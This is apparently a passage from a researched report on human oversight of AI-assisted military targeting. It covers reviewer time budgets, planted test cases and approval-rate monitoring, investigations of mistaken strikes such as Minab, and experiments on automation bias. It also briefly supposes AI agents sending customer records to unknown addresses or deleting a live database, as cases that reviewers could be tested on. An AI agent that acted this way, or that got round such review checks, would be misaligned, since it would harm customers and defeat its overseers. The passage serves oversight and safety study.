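The same calculation applies to companies that use AI agents. If agents submit 3,000 code changes a day to five engineers who each work eight hours, the engineers have 48 seconds for each change. The company can hire more engineers, have the agents submit fewer changes or openly decide which changes nobody will read. If it does none of these, the engineers will decide for themselves which changes to leave unread.

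### Spending the time where a mistake is likely

Some targets need much less review time than others. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 targets are low-risk, such as a rocket launcher that a drone has just filmed in an empty field, and need 15 minutes each. The other 400 are people in family homes and need two hours each. The total is 950 hours of work, which 40 people can do in a day. Giving every target two hours would take 84 people.

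The officers say they sorted their cases by the target's rank. That reserves time for the most valuable targets rather than for those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. If the software confuses a teacher with a junior militant of the same name, the teacher's family is in as much danger as if it had confused him with a general. Cases should get more time when the score is just above the threshold, the name is common, the phone recently changed hands, or a family is present.

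The sorting can go wrong too, especially if it relies on the software's own confidence. Supervisors should give a random sample of the low-risk cases the full two hours and count the mistakes they find.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can open a file and wait for the time to pass without reading it. Requiring reviewers to show evidence of their review is more useful. For example, they could have to name one source that wasn't used to calculate the score and explain what it adds. The system could combine the two approaches by blocking approval until the reviewer has opened the original evidence, and by alerting a supervisor when someone approves 30 cases in ten minutes.

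### Telling a good machine from an inattentive reviewer

Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who worries that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Supervisors could check for this by tracking how often reviewers approve the software's recommendations, but the approval rate can be hard to interpret. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations, only ten fewer than a reviewer who approves everything. A supervisor who sees a rate of 99 or 100 percent can't easily tell whether the software is excellent or the reviewer has stopped checking its recommendations.

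A supervisor can interpret the approval rate better if they know the software's error rate. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects only ten, the reviewer has approved at least 90 mistakes. An approval rate of 99 percent would therefore have been alarming given the error rate that Abraham's sources reported, but nobody has published the actual approval rate.

A supervisor can use test cases to check whether reviewers are catching mistakes, even without knowing the error rate among the real cases. Suppose the supervisor hides 20 cases with known mistakes among 1,000 real ones, such as a police officer, a militant's brother and a man with a second-hand phone, all wrongly listed as militants. An attentive reviewer might catch 16 of the mistakes and an inattentive reviewer only one or two, even if both approve nearly all the real cases. The supervisor should also add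 some correct cases that look odd, because a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting anything unusual.

The test cases have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them as tests. Adding 20 for every 1,000 real cases increases the workload by 2 percent. The greatest danger is that a reviewer approves a test case and somebody acts on it. Test cases should use invented people and addresses, and the software should block them from the strike system whatever the reviewer decides. A company testing the people who supervise its AI agents could similarly insert a request to send customer records to an unknown address, with the sending function disabled.

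A supervisor can insert only the kinds of mistake that someone has already thought of. A reviewer might catch every case involving a second-hand phone and still approve a man whom an informant had falsely accused, because the false report in the file looks like any other. To find such mistakes, the supervisor should have another reviewer independently check a random sample of approved cases.

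## Investigating errors and acting on the findings

Investigations of real strikes can reveal mistakes that no supervisor would have thought to test for, such as a radio reply from the wrong aircraft or a correction typed into a tool that didn't update the database. But few public investigations contain everything a designer needs to fix the system, and armed forces have often been slow to act on those that do.

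### What a useful error report contains

To improve a check, an engineer needs to know what the reviewer saw at the time, what else the organisation knew, and how long the reviewer had. Investigators should also name the earliest check that could have caught the mistake and explain why it didn't. An engineer can do very little with a finding such as "The analyst failed to verify the target", but can fix a specific fault if the finding is "The commander could dismiss the alert without adding new evidence".

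If software made the assessment, investigators also need the model's version, its input and its exact output. A company may replace the model within weeks, and the new version may not repeat the mistake. Somebody therefore has to save all three routinely, before anyone knows which cases will need investigating.

| Case | What outsiders can reconstruct | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The radar data and many of the crew's button presses | What the captain had called up on his own console |
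| Tornado, 2003 | Why the software labelled the jet a missile, in outline | The battery's operating mode |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Radio calls and long interviews | The screeners' chat log |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The crew's conversations and the coordinates | Many exact times |
| Kabul, 2021 | A summary, briefings and 66 partly redacted pages | Most of both inquiries |
| Aid convoy, Gaza, 2024 | Where the convoy plan got stuck and the order of the strikes | The sound on the drone video |
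| Minab, 2026 | Press accounts | The entire official report |

The Pentagon has published nothing nearly as detailed as the Kunduz report about any later strike. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly how crews identify targets could disguise a rocket depot. But the Pentagon could describe many faults in general terms without helping an enemy much. It sometimes withholds recommendations too. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* on 17 February 2026, eleven days before the Minab strike. Both of the report's recommendations are secret, and DoD OIG has no redacted version of it.

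### What a single case can't show

Investigators know the outcome, so clues to the mistake stand out to them far more than they did to the reviewer. Suppose a command approves 1,000 targets, and 200 of the files contain a possible warning sign, such as an old picture or an unanswered question. Five targets turn out to be wrong, and four of their files contained a possible warning sign. An investigator who reads only those five files will conclude that reviewers ignored a warning in 80 percent of the errors.

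This is true, but 196 of the 995 correct files also had a loose end, so a reviewer who approved a file with a loose end was right 98 percent of the time. Loose ends are still worth chasing, because a file with one is 16 times as likely to be wrong as a file without (2 percent against 0.125 percent). But the investigator can work out these figures only by also looking at the strikes that went well. One remedy is to mix the file, as it stood before the strike, with files from correct strikes and ask an outside reviewer which ones look doubtful.

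An AR 15-6 investigation rarely allows this kind of comparison, because the investigating officer is supposed to stay within the questions in the commander's appointment order, which usually concern one incident. An officer who suspects that the same fault has caused other strikes can say so, but would normally need a wider order to examine them.

The choice of which incidents to investigate also skews the record. The military investigates most thoroughly when a strike kills many people, when the dead include foreigners or children, or when journalists reach the site. If a drone crew mistakes a lone farmer for a fighter and kills him, and nobody complains, the military may permanently count him as a fighter. Strikes called off at the last moment leave even less of a record, although they would show which checks work.

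### Studies that look across cases

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser who warned about unchallenged assumptions, has probably done more than anyone to fill this gap. His work on Afghanistan produced the finding that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians. He could sort a large number of incidents by cause because he had access to military records, many of them secret. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because of that secrecy, and the military's own records will leave out people it never recognised as civilians.

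The share of cases attributed to misidentification seems to vary a lot with the war and with who is counting. In 2021, The New York Times analysed the Pentagon's reports on the air war in Iraq and Syria and found that the military had attributed only 4 percent of cases to misidentification. At the sites its reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so 17 percent isn't a precise estimate either. But the gap makes sense, since it is hard to discover from the air that someone killed as a fighter was a civilian.

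Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft, using secret data from the Afghan war for mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties, which contradicted the common belief that drones are safer because their crews can watch for longer. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, so the result doesn't prove that drones caused the difference. Even a careful investigation of a single strike could not have revealed this difference.

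For *In Search of Answers* (2020), the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) examined 228 US military investigations of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. They also interviewed military personnel. The military's investigators had visited the site in only 16 percent of the cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 49 (21.5 percent), so they had usually decided what happened by asking the side that fired. Some sites were too dangerous to visit, but investigators can often phone a survivor. The study relied on redacted files that the government had released, so the percentages may not hold for the investigations that remain secret.

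Congress ordered a third study, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), by McNerney and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They reviewed documents and interviewed officials and aid groups, and concluded that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm, and that commands preparing for a major war were especially unready. Interviews are good for finding out why a procedure fails, but they can't establish how often it does.

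The three studies agree that the military learned too little from its mistakes. But they are less independent than they look, because Lewis also co-wrote the RAND study.

### The plan that followed Kabul

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon published a plan to change this. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. According to DoD OIG (2026), Congress's audit office, the GAO, later counted 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies and found 61 of them in the plan.

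One objective of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* dealt with misidentification and biased thinking. Under the plan, red teams would help prevent mistaken identifications, much as the Air Force's inspector general had recommended after the Kabul strike, and each regional command would have officers responsible for civilian harm. The Joint Staff was to standardise the words analysts use for levels of certainty, which might have helped when analysts reported "possible children" in Uruzgan. CIVIC (2022) welcomed the plan and noted that it also called for standard investigation procedures. Commands were to treat allegations of civilian harm as "more likely than not" accurate, which Human Rights Watch (2022) called a reversal of routine denial.

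The plan's main weakness was that it measured progress by counting completed tasks. A command could write a policy, run a course and appoint an officer, and still misidentify as many people as before. The GAO recommended measuring whether the plan was working, but the Pentagon rejected the idea. Such measures are hard to design because mistaken strikes are rare and many go unnoticed. But the Pentagon could have planted mistakes in exercises and counted how many each strike cell caught before and after the training.

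### The killing of Lutfi Hassan Masto

On 3 May 2023 an American drone strike in north-western Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 56-year-old shepherd. Central Command announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader, but within weeks officials told The Washington Post that they doubted it. Central Command finished an investigation in November but did not publish a summary until May 2024. In the summary, it conceded that US forces had mistaken Masto for their target. It also said that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and that the targeting process could improve in several ways, which it did not specify.

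The summary attributes the mistake to US forces and doesn't mention a machine-generated assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the strike cell argued that the man with the sheep was a shepherd.

The case is weak evidence against the 2022 plan, because most of what the plan called for didn't exist when Masto died. The Army's revived red-team school began its first course in late August 2023, almost four months later, and on 21 December the Pentagon issued the instruction that made the plan standing policy.

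The later strike in Syria is much better evidence of whether the military learned from Kabul. Lieutenant General Said had called the Kabul strike unique, yet US forces killed the wrong man again in Syria, where they had no evacuation to protect. The military also took almost a year to admit the Syria mistake, compared with 19 days for Kabul. If the command had learned the lesson, it would at least have described the target as "a person we believe to be" an al-Qaeda leader until it had checked his identity.

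### How the reforms stalled

The inspectors judged that by February 2025 most of the Pentagon's 11 objectives were "mostly complete" and the rest partly complete. The Joint Special Operations Command had developed its own training on biased thinking and made it part of mission rehearsals. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was teaching courses and advising commands, and the Army was building a shared database of incidents.

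Even then, the objective on misidentification was among those only partly complete. The inspectors doubted that the Joint Staff's work on standard terms for certainty would achieve what the plan intended. They also found that the committee in charge didn't decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the three-year plan, and that it relied largely on the offices' own reports to track progress.

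That February, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing or greatly shrinking the centre. Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the services acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to open in October 2025. One regional command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. ProPublica reports that Wes Bryant, the former airman who had written defending strike cells, lost his job at the centre in the cuts. Lawmakers led by Crow and Warren cite public reporting that about 90 percent of the mission is gone.

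The Pentagon denies that it is breaking the law that requires the centre and a civilian-casualty policy. Its policy chief told the inspectors that the centre still had full-time staff, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* describes a hearing at which Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader the opposite. The inspectors took a middle position, saying that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the law. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the inspectors' evaluation was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

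Military staff also made the practical argument to inspectors that misidentification wastes munitions and takes people away from their normal work to deal with the consequences. This might persuade an official who cares mainly about "lethality", because a missile that hits a shepherd by mistake does not hit the al-Qaeda leader it was meant for.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike. The cuts could explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike, but not why the school's record was wrong, since it had been wrong for years before 2025. A larger staff would have had a better chance of checking the buildings around a naval base, but only if commanders had let the checks delay the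 target list, and they had already bypassed the alerts.

### What happened to the Minab report

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. Cohen's sources said that analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab attack. In those stages, the analysts established that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency usually go through all the imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage, which the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

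A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators should have no connection to agencies involved in the strike. This reasoning has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency kept the record that listed the school as military and would have been reviewing its own work. But the agency could have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault, and one of the sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together.

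The same source suspected that leaders wanted to avoid another politically embarrassing assessment. In 2025 the agency had assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contradicting President Trump's claim, and its director later lost his job. These events make the suspicion plausible, but it is one anonymous person's reading of other people's motives.

A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, conducted the investigation and submitted the findings in April to Central Command, which kept them. An outside investigator is only a partial safeguard if the command under investigation controls the findings. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. This is harder to defend than withholding the report from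 the public, because those commanders could have used the information to avoid hitting another school.

In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Admiral Cooper saying that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July the Pentagon told Stewart and Ali that it was "ongoing". The senators who wrote to Hegseth that month wanted an unclassified version of the inquiry and a plan of specific corrections within a week. A draft defence bill already included a provision to restrict three-quarters of his travel budget until he handed over details of the attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026).

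In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand again called for their release (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). The findings were still unpublished in late November, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

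### Who should answer for a mistake

Bereaved families and human rights groups often want the people responsible punished, and they have reason to think the military seldom punishes anyone. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. The New York Times found no disciplinary action in any of the more than 1,300 casualty reports it obtained. If officers know they will never be punished for approving a wrong target, some will check less carefully, especially when a superior is demanding more targets.

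The argument against punishment is that it can leave the real fault in place. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator, who may have had little control over the machine, takes the blame and so protects the machine's reputation and its makers. She draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases the public story centred on human error, although confusing instruments or automation had contributed. These few case studies show how this happens but can't establish how common it is.

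The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could easily have become such a crumple zone. They had followed their training, and the software had labelled the aircraft using criteria they didn't write. Punishing them would have left the same criteria in use in every other battery.

The Gaza convoy strike is a harder case. Within days, Israel dismissed two officers who had broken the rules, so this wasn't simply scapegoating. But the dismissals did not make it more likely that the next convoy's plan would reach the brigade.

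Blame can also shift from people to software. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for Minab, but the article lists AI as one of several causes. A commander who bypassed a warning would benefit from that headline, much as an aircraft manufacturer benefits from a finding of "pilot error".

A fair test of responsibility is whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently. The Patriot crew had about a minute and almost no outside information. The commanders who bypassed the alerts before the Iran war had a warning and the authority to heed it, so they probably bear much more responsibility. The test also applies to whoever designed an alert that people could ignore and whoever decided how many targets each reviewer had to check.

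### What aviation does differently

Civil aviation separates investigating accidents from punishing people for them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under international rules, the purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but through separate proceedings. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply publicly within 90 days to any addressed to the department, even if the department doesn't adopt them.

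Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to send these to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens, because some pilots report far more than others, but the reports are useful for finding hazards such as a confusing chart or a badly placed switch before they cause a fatal accident.

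Near misses are also much more common than disasters. If reviewers catch 19 of every 20 wrong targets, there are 19 near misses to study for each mistaken strike, and in each one someone can explain what made them look again. Because nobody died, those people have little to fear from talking.

Armed forces can't copy all of this. Airlines have a commercial incentive to keep their passengers alive, but militaries have no such incentive to protect the victims of strikes, who are usually foreigners. Investigators may be unable to reach the site, and enemies will read whatever the military publishes. Even so, a body outside the chain of command, whose staff have security clearances, could see the secret files and publish an unclassified account by a fixed date. It would need a legal right to the evidence. When the inspectors evaluated the civilian-harm plan, Pentagon officials refused to let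 them watch a meeting of the committee in charge or see the tool for tracking progress.

Companies that use AI agents have fewer excuses than militaries for failing to investigate errors. When a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a live database, the company can save the request, the model's version and the detail that revealed the mistake, and pass them to a team that doesn't manage the reviewer. If ten reviewers report the same confusing description, the team should fix the approval screen. It should also tell the reviewers what it changed, because people who never hear back will eventually stop reporting.

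## Choosing safeguards: what experiments on human reviewers have found

The Kabul investigators established that nobody in the strike cell had raised a concern, but they couldn't test whether a sceptic would have changed the outcome. Experimenters can test similar safeguards by giving many people the same cases, changing one feature of the review and counting the mistakes. Most recent experiments with professionals come from medicine, where researchers can recruit volunteers fairly easily and usually know the right answer.

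### How often people follow wrong advice

The early experiments used flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups monitoring a simulated flight, one with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and one without it. The group without the aid did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students, and the researchers had told both groups that the ordinary instruments were completely reliable. The students with the aid could therefore have caught its mistakes by reading the instruments.

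*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) turned to a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then got advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

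Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people knew more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. As scores increased, that chance rose to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest scores. The researchers argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

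These differences are modest, and the experimenters could not assign knowledge at random, so something else about well-informed people may explain them. Changing an answer is also sometimes the right choice, so someone who never did it would seem free of automation bias while rejecting a lot of good advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) separated good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

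The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably an overestimate, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

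Military training may not explain the cadets' better result, because the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but the groups may have differed in other ways, since they had surveyed the public three years earlier and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

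Doctors can be far more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

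Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### Time pressure and rare mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7 percent. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger, apparently because the experts relied more on the AI's estimate.

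The AI also made up for some of the accuracy that the experts lost under time pressure when they worked alone. A hurried reviewer can therefore benefit more from an accurate AI and be harmed more by its mistakes. In earlier experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. None of this shows how much accuracy an army would gain by giving each target 15 minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the experiment with the experts tested a different task and much smaller differences in time.

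Rare mistakes are harder to study. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The finding fits Hawley's account of why the Patriot was hard to supervise.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial, in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 percent). In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the AI's error and made the diagnosis worse. But these pathologists knew they were in a trial, and some reviewers will see mistakes much less often than 2.3 percent of the time.

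If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 100,000 reviews to observe 100 mistakes. To need fewer reviews, most experimenters plant errors in a third to half of the cases. Participants may then become suspicious much sooner than they would at work, so these experiments probably understate how often people miss rare mistakes.

### Explanations, citations and confidence scores

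An explanation should help a reviewer notice bad reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Their update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers. The newer experiments may differ in other ways too, so this result justifies testing explanations again but doesn't prove that they work.

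In the best recent test, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, a plain AI diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group with no AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given a plain diagnosis.

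Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because the AI was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The difference between those two groups of radiologists also became less certain after the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics.

Citations can lead reviewers into error even when they read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources and judge whether the sources supported it. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but they abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

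When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the AI kept theirs in eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so difficult questions may explain some of the gap. Still, a reviewer should have access to evidence that the AI didn't select, because a wrong answer can come with a genuine source that seems to support it.

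Visual explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants saw heatmaps and a yes-or-no verdict from an AI. Students' accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

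Confidence scores help reviewers only if they are accurate. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house values in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model. Such a score would have misled anyone using the US Air Force's experimental targeting tool, because the tool's confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Designers should check the scores against real outcomes before showing them to reviewers.

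### Answering before the machine does

If a reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the machine's, the machine can't influence that first judgment. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in 2021, along with a forced wait and one in which people had to ask for the AI's advice. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could easily reject a useful safeguard.

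Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared showing 70 American doctors an AI's opinion before or after they gave their own answer. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent after seeing it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better than those who answered first. Doctors using ordinary reference sources scored 75 percent overall.

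This is weaker evidence against answering first than it seems. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87 percent in the main results, so doctors would usually benefit from giving its opinion more weight. A fair test would also include enough wrong advice to show whether answering first helps people resist it.

Doctors in the trial who answered first had to paste their answers into the AI system, and the researchers saw signs that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. The software should therefore keep each answer hidden until both the person and the AI have finished. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, although the difference was not significant in the main comparison.

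Reviewers should be allowed to give "unsure" as their first answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice but only 1 percent of the time with it. A supervisor who sees only the final answers would miss almost all of this information about where reviewers needed help.

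There is less evidence on requiring reviewers to give reasons. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The result supports asking reviewers specific questions about the evidence, but it doesn't show that making them fill in a text box with their reasons would work.

### Second readers and the opposite case

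A machine can serve as the second reader. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

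This is one of the most useful results for designers because the warning pointed doctors to particular answers that needed checking. But the trial can't separate the benefit of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. If four models learned the same false fact from similar training data, all the lights could be green for a wrong answer.

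None of these trials tested having a second person review the case without seeing the first person's answer. The argument for that safeguard still relies mainly on the calculation that two independent reviewers are less likely to both miss an error than one reviewer alone is to miss it.

The classic remedy for confirmation bias is to consider the opposite. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. The students still favoured the study they agreed with when they were told to be fair, but not when they were asked whether they would have judged each study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite.

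That is good evidence for giving reviewers a specific mental task, although judging a study about the death penalty is very different from watching a car. Listing other possibilities may not be enough. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the list of five diagnoses improved accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over no AI, which was not statistically significant. The AI wrote the list, so the radiologists had little need to think of alternatives themselves. The advice was also weaker, as the AI's top diagnosis was right in only 65 percent of cases. These experiments give some support for assigning a sceptic, but none tested one in a team.

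### Training, warnings and accountability

Doctors can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had studied how to evaluate AI output diagnosed six cases. Half of them received recommendations with planted errors in three cases, and they scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than the doctors who saw no planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

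The doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 percent used it, according to NEJM Clinician. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also didn't test the practice on realistic machine mistakes that the Patriot crews had lacked.

Warnings are easier to add and may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in experiments with a diagnostic task. The researchers invented the disease, the images and the AI so that nobody could use earlier knowledge. But a doctor who has already seen hundreds of correct recommendations may give less attention to a general warning.

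In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots of airline-type aircraft answerable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did better, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so these results don't prove that an organisation can produce the same effect by threatening punishment.

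Money had a clearer effect in the 2026 experiments on saying "I don't know". Participants who could earn money for correct answers overrode the AI more and were more accurate. But they still declined to answer only 7 percent of the time with AI advice, compared with 35 percent without it. An employer should therefore reward careful checking and make it acceptable to be unsure. Rewarding reviewers for the number of approvals would discourage both.

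### When the machine is better than its reviewer

A reviewer can improve with a machine's help and still make the machine's decisions worse. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

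The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46 on the same scale. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments with the same design illustrates the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

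Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis*, for which AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, covers 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used to measure the second gap, because most studies hadn't tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as an idea to test in new experiments because they didn't control for all the other differences between studies.

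A more accurate machine needs a more selective reviewer. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of its mistakes but also overrides some correct decisions.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can override before doing more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
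| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct decisions would greatly improve the results of a machine that is right 80 percent of the time. With a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, the same reviewer would correct 30 mistakes but create about 48 new ones.

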